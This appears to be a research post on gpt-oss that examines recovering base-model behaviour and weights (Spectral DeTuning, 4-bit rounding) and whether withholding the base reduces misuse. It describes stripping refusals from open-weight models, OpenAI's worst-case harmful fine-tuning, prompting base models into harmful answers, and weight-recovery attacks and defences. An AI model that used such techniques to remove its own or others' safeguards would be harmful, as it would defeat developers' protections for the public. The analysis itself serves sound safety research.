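The base models were not well calibrated either. Their entropy started close to their log loss but rose as they generated more text, because each odd word made the next one harder to predict. A faithful copy of a base model should therefore show the same rise over a long text. A copy that stayed calibrated for a thousand tokens would produce better writing than the base model but match its behavior less closely.

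Baldelli and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss-20b has a perplexity of 103.7 on PALOMA, a collection of text from many domains, compared with 9.8 for Qwen3-14B, which is also post-trained. These perplexities correspond to log losses of 4.64 and 2.28 per token. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But gpt-oss tokens would have to be about twice as long as Qwen's to explain the whole gap, which is very unlikely. The early user who guessed that gpt-oss would predict ordinary text unusually badly seems to have been right.

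Surprisingly, the version of the random-number training that used random draws also cut the perplexity of gpt-oss-20b from 103.7 to 70.2, or by about 0.39 in log loss. Random numbers can't teach a model what web pages contain, so at least part of the excess loss must come from how gpt-oss spreads its probabilities and not from missing knowledge. This is encouraging for recovery fine-tuning. But 70.2 is still very high, and without OpenAI's base model we can't tell how much of the remaining excess post-training caused.

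### Base-like text from a start token

Some post-trained models can write like a base model without further fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the special token that marks the start of a document. The first three texts it produced began as the title of a randomised medical trial, an account of the medieval roots of Cinderella, and a Python program.

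A likely reason is that instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the assistant's replies. It doesn't directly train what the model predicts after a start token alone, with no user message or chat template. If we view this Llama model as a mixture of chat and web-page predictors, a web page is still very probable after a start token alone.

gpt-oss seems to be different. Morris couldn't prompt it into base-like text, and the early user got gibberish or ChatGPT-style prose when the chat markers were missing. The comparison is loose, because the user's prompts contained some text and Llama's did not. The models also differ in size and in the amount of reinforcement learning they received. But it does suggest that the effort needed to get base-like text varies a lot from one post-trained model to another, and that gpt-oss is among the harder cases.

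Marek and colleagues used these texts to try to keep a model from forgetting old knowledge while it learns something new. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalized changes in its predictions on the start-token texts. This almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. However, the penalty preserves the instruct model's predictions whether or not they match the base model's.

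They also tried Olmo 3's pretraining data as a substitute for Llama's. When they mixed in ordinary next-token training on that text, Llama forgot more than it did with no protection against forgetting. They suggest this happened because the training forced Llama to learn an unfamiliar distribution. Recovery fine-tuning could have the same effect, although the very low learning rate Morris used should reduce the risk.

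### A direct test

Olmo 3 7B Think is a good candidate for the controlled comparison that can't be run on gpt-oss, because it is also a reasoning model and its base model is public.

A researcher would fine-tune Think on FineWeb with Morris's settings, then measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model from the true base, on text that neither the base nor the recovery run has trained on. The share of the gap that the fine-tuning closed is

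$$R = 1 - \frac{D(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{recovered})}{D(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{post-trained})}.$$

Some of the remaining gap would come from FineWeb, because training on any new text changes a model. The researcher would measure this by fine-tuning the true base model in the same way. Suppose the divergence from the base is 0.40 for Think, 0.10 for the recovered model and 0.03 for the fine-tuned base (all invented). Then $R$ is 75%, and even the fine-tuned base would score only about 93%. A second run on Olmo's real pretraining data would show how much an outsider loses by having to use a substitute.

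The test texts should include code, worked mathematics and a language other than English, because a high $R$ on web pages alone could mostly reflect style. The researcher should also compare the two models' log loss on web pages, to check that fitting FineWeb hasn't pushed the recovered model's loss below the true base's.

To test calibration, the researcher would have each model write several thousand texts of about 1,000 tokens from the same openings, then plot the model's entropy at each position next to its log loss on human text. The recovered model's curves should match the base model's, including the upward drift.

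Testing variety takes more care, because a base model often doesn't follow instructions. Each prompt should contain a few examples, such as three story ideas followed by a blank for a fourth, and every model should answer it at a temperature of 1. The average distance between a model's answers and their Vendi score would show whether the amount of variety had returned. To check whether the answers vary in the same way as the base model's, the researcher would also measure the distance between the two models' answers. If the recovery worked, they should be no further apart than two sets of answers from the base model. On tasks with checkable answers, the researcher should repeat this comparison using only the correct ones.

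These tests would take little compute. By the rule of thumb used for Morris's run, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 197 million tokens would take about six hours on one H200, and the testing would probably take longer. Applying the result to gpt-oss is harder. If $R$ were around 80% for Olmo, Qwen and Llama alike, we could reasonably expect something similar for gpt-oss-20b-base. If it ranged from 30% to 90% depending on how each developer had done its post-training, the experiment would provide very little evidence about gpt-oss, because OpenAI has never described its post-training data in detail.

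## How far post-training moves the weights, and whether the originals can be computed

A model can match a base model's probabilities without having its weights, so even a perfect result on such tests would leave open whether anyone can compute the original parameters. For each weight matrix in a released model,

$$W_{\text{released}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the net change that post-training made. An outsider has only the left-hand side. Splitting it into its two parts takes some further knowledge of $\Delta$, and the best source of that is models whose developers published both checkpoints.

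### How many weights change, and by how much

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its V3 base model for more than 8,000 steps, and 86% of the weights did not change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

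Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. The files use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Training may therefore have changed many more weights by amounts too small for the file to record. This doesn't matter for weight recovery, because the published base file has the same rounded values.

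Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, made the same comparison on other models and found a wider spread:

| Starting checkpoint | Resulting model | Training | Weights unchanged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning | Tulu 3 70B DPO | preference training | 95.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | R1-Zero | reinforcement learning | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
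| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | reinforcement learning | 85.7% | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | reinforcement learning | 46.5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Satori-SFT-7B | supervised fine-tuning | 21.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised fine-tuning | 2.8% | Wu and colleagues |

The number of changed weights doesn't show how far they moved. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) measured the change relative to the size of the original weights in Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by 0.03%, while mid-training on about 27 billion tokens moved them by 17.5%, roughly 580 times as far. Mid-training normally comes before the base checkpoint, but the data here included chat transcripts and worked solutions, so the result gives some idea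 of how far a very heavy round of supervised fine-tuning could move the weights.

OpenAI did not disclose how much data it used for the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of gpt-oss, so its $\Delta$ could fall almost anywhere in this range.

### What happens inside each matrix

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the changes. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

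$$W = U\Sigma V^T.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions. The matrix scales the component of its input along each column by a singular value, the corresponding diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, and turns that component to point along the matching column of $U$.

Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models made from it, Qwen's instruct version and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model. (This is probably the distilled model in the last row of the table. If Wu and colleagues compared it with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of the mathematics version, the 2.8% also reflects Qwen's own mathematics training.) He and Cao found that post-training multiplied nearly all the larger singular values by about the same factor $\alpha$, and rotated the left and right singular vectors by nearly the same rotation $Q$:

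$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}Q)(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})(V_{\text{base}}Q)^T.$$

Neither pattern appeared when they compared the base with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining data.

To test the first pattern, they replaced the post-trained models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruct model's score on GSM8K went from 85.1% to 85.6%, and its score on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. The reasoning model improved on both, but the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer had probably lowered its original scores. Both models scored zero on every test when given singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B instead.

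To test the second, they removed the rotation from one side of the attention matrices, and the models produced nonsense. They then rebuilt the missing rotation from the one on the other side. The instruct model recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it recovered only to 41.3%, compared with 48.0% originally.

He and Cao call this last step "restoration", but it restored the instruct model, not the base. An outsider also can't use it, because the formula for the rebuilt rotation contains the base model's singular vectors. Copying layers back from the base requires access to the base weights too.

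The two patterns may mainly be a sign that the change was small. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

and change the top-right entry from 0 to 0.01. The left singular vectors turn by 13.1 degrees and the right ones by 13.4 degrees, while the singular values change by only about 0.1%. Large matrices have many singular values this close together, so almost any small change produces large, nearly matching rotations. This doesn't explain why the singular values would all grow or shrink by the same factor, however.

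*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves the singular values almost unchanged, but that supervised fine-tuning distorts them. This is hard to reconcile with He and Cao, who found the same regularity after both. The results may differ partly because He and Cao don't count a uniform rescaling as a distortion.

Even if He and Cao's formula held exactly, it would not reveal the base. An outsider can decompose the released matrix, but every possible rotation $Q$ then gives a different candidate:

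$$W_{\text{base}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,U_{\text{post}}\,Q^T\,\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,Q\,V_{\text{post}}^T.$$

A 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, the natural size in gpt-oss, has 8,294,400 entries. A rotation of that size has 4,145,760 free parameters, so the formula leaves about half the unknowns in each matrix.

### How little it takes to get an assistant

Experiments on behaviour also suggest that the step from base to assistant is small. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of safety disclaimers.

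Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants without further training. They used a prompt with a system message and three example answers in the friendly, structured style of ChatGPT. In their evaluation, the best base models given this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

Those were chat models from 2023, before long written-out reasoning became standard. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found something similar for reasoning in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026). They supplied the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo 3 7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's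 answers with "Alright" and a comma raised its score from 72% to 87%, about level with its reinforcement-learning version.

They found these openings without looking at any correct answers. They listed 20 openings to which the base model already gave high probability, used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models mostly to choose such openings themselves. It raised the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the two versions of a model differed most at the first two positions and very little after that.

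The opening gets its effect from associations in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mix and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems. A model trained on the unedited mix solved 2.4% with the same opening, and responded to it by inventing a problem about chicken nuggets. Mid-training is only one source of these associations, since "okay" already raised accuracy before mid-training and still led to reasoning in the model whose mid-training mix no longer contained the word.

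This result applies to models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think and gpt-oss also had supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing top-ranked tokens also misses a lot. If post-training raises a token's probability from 50% to 90%, the token still ranks first in both models, so Lin and colleagues' method would record no change, although most of the variety has gone. Small differences accumulate too. If two models' top-ranked tokens differ at 22% of positions, their answers will on average diverge within about five tokens.

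### Why a small change is still hard to reverse

A short prompt can make a base model act like an assistant, and a small change to the weights can bring back base-like behaviour. Morris's small low-rank update was enough to make gpt-oss-20b write like a web page again. But restoring the behaviour doesn't recover the original weights. Someone who has the post-trained weights and knows how far they moved still can't compute the originals without knowing the direction of the move.

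Knowing how a very similar model changed would help only a little in recovering the base. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained the same Granite base on two mixes of data, one with science and one without. The two models moved almost equally far, by 0.175 and 0.177, but the cosine between the two changes was only 0.52. If the base were secret and someone subtracted the exact change in one model from the other model, the result would still be 98% as far from the base as that other model was. With the best possible scaling of the change, it would still be 85% as far.

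Separate reinforcement learning runs have even less in common. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same starting checkpoint and found that the changes in each layer were nearly perpendicular, so the direction of one model's changes gives almost no information about the direction of the other's. Which weights change is somewhat more predictable. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds, the weights that changed overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% by chance.

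In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights are identical to the base model's, but someone without the base wouldn't know which 86%. If the changed weights were scattered at random, recording their positions would take about 0.58 bits for every weight in the model, or 1.5 gigabytes for a model the size of gpt-oss-20b. Recovering the base would also require the original values of the changed weights.

Post-training can also bring different starting points close together. The probability of Olmo's preferred opening rose from 0.14 in the base model to 0.65 after reinforcement learning, and Qwen's rose from 0.04 to 0.58. The original probabilities can't be worked out from the final two alone, so a researcher who wanted to restore them would have to guess or estimate them from some other model.

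### Spectral DeTuning

Outsiders can recover the original weights almost perfectly in one situation, when they have several LoRA fine-tunes of the same hidden original. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed how to do this with a method called Spectral DeTuning. The method needs only the finished weights, with the LoRA corrections already merged in. It uses no training data and doesn't run the models.

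Each of the $n$ models has a matrix $W_i = W + M_i$, where $W$ is the hidden original and $M_i$ is a correction of rank at most $r$. The method looks for the $W$ and $M_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert W_i - (W + M_i)\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem is easy if one holds the other fixed. The algorithm starts with the average of all the $W_i$ as its guess for $W$, then repeats two steps:

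1. For each model, it computes $W_i - W$ and keeps only the $r$ largest singular values with their vectors. This is the best rank-$r$ estimate of $M_i$.
2. It subtracts each estimated $M_i$ from its $W_i$ and averages the results to get a new $W$.

Here is an invented example with three models and corrections of rank 1. The hidden original is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

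The first model adds 3 to the top-left entry, the second adds 3 to the middle entry, and the third adds 3 to the bottom-right entry. An outsider sees 7, 4 and 4 in the top-left corners of the three matrices, and the average is 5.

Subtracting this average matrix from the first model leaves 2, −1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm keeps only the largest singular value, so its estimate of the first correction is a 2 in the top-left corner. Removing it turns the 7 into a 5. The other two models still have a 4 there, so the new average is 4.33. The next two rounds give 4.11 and 4.04. The error shrinks to a third each time, and the other two diagonal entries converge in the same way.

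Taking a vote on each entry would solve this example. Real LoRA corrections change every entry of a matrix, so no two models have the same value at any entry, and voting fails. But each correction acts along only a few directions, which the singular value decomposition finds.

Horwitz and colleagues measured success by the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error per weight, averaged over the layers. They recovered the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five LoRA models downloaded from an online marketplace. One of these models alone had an error of −6.9, while the recovered weights had an error of −17.8, a typical difference of about one billionth per weight. The recovered model's images were almost indistinguishable from the original's.

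They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA, first on instruction data and then with preference training. The error fell from −8.7 to −16.5 with 12 models from the first stage, and from −9.9 to −22.1 with eight from the second. In the second case, the recovered model's answers closely matched the original's. The recovery took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop GPUs.

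The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one model from another cancels the original and leaves $M_i - M_j$, whose rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. With enough of these comparisons, the attacker can work out every rank, and this gave the right answer in all of hundreds of trials. Subtraction also reveals a model made from a different original. When Horwitz and colleagues included a model made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, its difference from each of the others had full rank, so they could discard it.

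### Why it doesn't work on gpt-oss

OpenAI released one model of each size. With only one model, Spectral DeTuning averages a single matrix, so the difference between that matrix and the average is zero, and the method returns the released weights unchanged.

More models would help only if their corrections had low rank. Each new model adds one known matrix $W_i$ and one unknown correction $M_i$, so there is always one more unknown than equations. A rank limit compensates for this because a rank-16 correction to a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix has only about 1% as many free parameters as the matrix. Full post-training doesn't limit the rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes few weights, but that the changes have 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Horwitz and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as probably the hardest case and leave it to future work.

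In October 2025 OpenAI published two more models with the same architecture, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which classify content according to a policy that the user writes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as fine-tunes of the corresponding gpt-oss models, which had already been post-trained. Subtracting the gpt-oss weights from the safeguard weights therefore shows only what the safeguard training changed, not how the earlier post-training changed the base model.

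The same is true of the LoRA fine-tunes that outsiders have made, including Morris's. Running Spectral DeTuning on a dozen LoRA fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b would, even if it worked perfectly, recover only gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can already download.

A developer could also expose its hidden base's weights by publishing several models trained from that base with reinforcement learning alone. If there were three models and each had changed a random 14% of the weights, at least two would still have the base's value for about 95% of the weights, and taking the most common value would recover it. The real figure would be lower, because separate runs tend to change the same weights more often than chance would predict. OpenAI hasn't published such a set. Its two gpt-oss models differ in size, and both had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

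### What rounding to 4 bits removes

Even someone who knew exactly how OpenAI's post-training had changed gpt-oss couldn't subtract that change to get the original expert weights, because OpenAI released the post-trained expert weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format.

A 4-bit number in this format can have only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each block of weights shares a scale, which is a power of two. If the scale is 1/64, every weight between about 0.0195 and 0.0273 is rounded to 0.0234. That range contains 64 different bfloat16 values, and the file stores all of them as the same number, so the original value can't be computed from the file alone.

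The rounding error in this example is typically about a tenth of the weight, whereas reinforcement learning moved Granite by 0.03% of the size of its weights. If OpenAI's training had moved its weights as little, rounding would have changed the expert weights hundreds of times as much as the training did, and most of the 4-bit values would be the same as if OpenAI had rounded the base model. Those values would approximate the base experts fairly closely, though an outsider couldn't confirm this. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning probably moved the weights further. OpenAI also kept the rounding in place during post-training, so any useful change to the experts had to be large enough to persist after rounding.

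The rounding is a much smaller obstacle to distribution recovery. gpt-oss runs well with 4-bit experts, which suggests that the lost digits have little effect on its output. The attention layers and embeddings, about 9% of the smaller model, were not rounded this way, so for them the unknown $\Delta$ is the only obstacle.

### Later attacks and defences

Spectral DeTuning still appears to be the leading method for recovering original weights. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, May 2026) describes it as the state of the art and tests its own defence against it. No published attack on fully fine-tuned models seems to have replaced it.

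An attack from June 2026 does work on models with full-rank changes, but it needs the pretrained weights, which are missing for gpt-oss. It targets a defense in which developers multiply a fine-tuned model's weights by a secret matrix $P$ so that others can't merge the model with their own. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) points out that in one image classifier, fine-tuning had changed the weights by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their size. The attacker can therefore ignore the change, look for the matrix that turns the protected weights back into the public pretrained ones, and apply it to undo $P$. This recovers the fine-tuned model with its small change intact.

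Ahn and colleagues designed a defence for models that run on phones and similar devices. They move the largest few singular components from each weight matrix into the LoRA adapters, parts of which stay locked in secure hardware. Without the keys, the model produces garbage. Spectral DeTuning failed to recover the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 weights even from a large collection of protected adapters. A developer couldn't protect an open release like gpt-oss this way, because everyone who downloads it has to be able to run it.

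The defence held up less well against ordinary fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues measured how well each model's images matched their captions. The original scored 0.267 and the protected version 0.118. One pass of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the protected version's score to 0.231, recovering 76% of the loss. An older defence, NNSplitter, lost all its effect on this score after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

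## What withholding the base model does for misuse risk

OpenAI's original gpt-oss weights are probably out of reach, but someone who wants help with a crime doesn't need them. They need a capable model that doesn't refuse. A safety case for withholding the base has to show that its absence makes such a model harder to get. Developers have rarely argued this in public, but the case would presumably go as follows:

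1. A base model has had no training to refuse harmful requests.
2. This makes it a freer starting point than an assistant for harmful fine-tuning.
3. Without it, misuse is harder.

### Base models sometimes refuse

During post-training, OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, so the withheld base models never had this training. Base models can still refuse without it. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused 3% of harmless ones. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism already present after pretraining.

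ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data could explain much of this, and outsiders know little about what those two models trained on. But the transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B trained on the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, and it still refused 13% of harmful requests, according to the author's comment in the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*. The prompt presented the request as part of a conversation with an assistant, and a refusal is one plausible way to continue such a conversation.

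The base model of gpt-oss would probably refuse some requests too, since its training data runs to June 2024. Such refusals are not a reliable safeguard, because they are a by-product of the training text, and in these tests only about half of the harmful requests were refused.

### Which checkpoint an attacker would choose

*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that, with suitable prompts and no further training, Llama 2 base models gave answers about as risky as those of Llama 2 chat models fine-tuned for harm. GPT-4 rated the 70-billion-parameter base model's answers 4.20 out of 5 and those of the fine-tuned chat model of the same size 3.70. These results contradict what the paper describes as a prevalent assumption, that base models are hard to misuse because they follow instructions badly.

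These ratings are an odd measure of risk because each averages five scores, for relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail, and only relevance reflects whether the model did what the malicious user asked. With a different set of prompts, the same base model scored 1.22 for relevance, so it hardly ever complied, but 4.99 for both clarity and factuality. Its average of 3.29 was higher than when it received the requests with no examples, even though it complied far more often without them. On relevance alone, the base model still scored higher than the fine-tuned chat model, by 4.22 to 3.14, but the chat model had received only a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

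The experiment suggests that a base model can be dangerous without further training. It doesn't show that a base model is the better starting point for harmful fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the chat models. No published study seems to have given the base and post-trained versions of one model the same harmful training and compared the results.

Most attackers would probably prefer the post-trained version because it already follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. An attacker who started from the base model would have to train it to do these things. The main obstacle to misusing the post-trained model is its refusals, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews research indicating that people can cheaply train such safeguards out of open-weight models.

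A base model would be more useful to someone who wanted to add a lot of new knowledge through further pretraining, because it has no assistant training for the added text to disturb. They would then need to do their own post-training to make the model useful, which a rival AI company or a government might be able to do, but a lone criminal probably couldn't.

The choice of checkpoint may also matter less than model size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the difference between what an open-weight model refuses to do and what it can do without its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, dangerous capabilities increased with model size.

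### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a GPU budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of further post-training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers started their fine-tuning from a nearly finished post-trained checkpoint, not from the base model.

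They first made a version that refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained for each domain and compared the results with o3, OpenAI's closed-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability in both domains. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss's scores with the expert scores that Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's model card use as baselines.

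| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | one point higher | about level with Kimi K2 | below 80% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | below 54% |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | lower | no clear difference | above 20% |
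| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | lower | clearly higher | below 36.4% |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Some of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version, with refusals removed, beat the expert baseline.

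In the cybersecurity tests, the released gpt-oss never refused, so a base model without refusal training would have had no advantage. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. No model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues observed came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

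OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach "High" in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because the other models received no harmful fine-tuning and, in OpenAI's own tests, had no web browser. But OpenAI acknowledges that it may not have found gpt-oss's full capabilities, because its training sets were small and its tools were simple. OpenAI was also judging its own product against its own threshold, though it asked outside experts to review the method and reports acting on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine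 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

The test does not count withholding the base model as a protection. It assumes that attackers can remove the safeguards and measures what they could do next. If the fine-tuned model had reached "High", keeping the base model private would not have solved the problem, because the attack started from a near-copy of the weights that OpenAI was about to publish.

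The test doesn't show that the base would have been safe to release, either. That would follow only if nobody could make the base more dangerous than the post-trained model, and Wallace and colleagues don't report trying. They say that additional pretraining, for example on documents that OpenAI filtered out, might add more than their reinforcement learning did. This is the most plausible way a published base could increase the risk.

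Withholding the base model would prevent a catastrophe only if the base model were dangerous and the post-trained model were not, even after harmful fine-tuning. This could happen if post-training permanently erased dangerous knowledge. But the experiments on memorised books suggest that post-training mostly suppresses what a model knows, so such cases are probably rare.

### Filtering the pretraining data

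A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by excluding it from the pretraining data. Neither the base model nor any model made from it should then have that knowledge, whichever checkpoint the developer publishes.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially hazardous biology, from the training data. It also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets.

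Halving the biology data for gpt-oss seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general benchmarks and was trained on the full amount of biology data. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The comparison tests the reduction in data but not the weapons filters, which o4-mini may also have had. A model can still learn a fact from half as many documents, so halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing every document on a topic.

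O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. They automatically flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A more lenient filter used a small classifier in the final stage of training to decide which flagged documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

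They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't fall.

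O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas defences added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Morris used at most 197 million tokens on gpt-oss-20b, and probably closer to 24 million, so the filtered models withstood at least 1.5 times as much training, and perhaps 13 times. The comparison is rough because the models and goals were different. But Morris needed only ordinary web pages to bring back behaviour that was already in the weights, whereas hundreds of millions of tokens on the missing subject did not fully make up for what the filtered models had never learned.

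In another experiment, closer to what Morris did, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change. So recovery fine-tuning on web pages might well bring back hazardous knowledge that post-training only suppressed, but it shouldn't bring back knowledge that filtering kept out.

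Filtering isn't a complete defence. The 305-million-token attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or roughly $100 at the rental price assumed for Morris's run. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily train for longer. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably take rarer expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

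A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the test questions came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. This matters for gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to browse the web. The added danger may be small, since someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model.

Filtering pretraining data also seems to work better for removing specialised knowledge than general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that writing abusive text requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. A filtered base model might know little about pathogens and still produce hate speech on request.

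O'Brien and colleagues published their models, none of which had gone through formal instruction training, but withheld the documents they had filtered out. This reverses OpenAI's choice to publish the assistant and withhold the base model, and it makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what a model learns in pretraining.

### Who is slowed down

Withholding the base model makes misuse slightly harder for some people, and how much this matters depends on who they are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often don't specify which attackers they have in mind, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. By these measures, withholding the base would barely hinder the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's test, but it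 might lead someone with no technical skill and only an evening to spare to give up.

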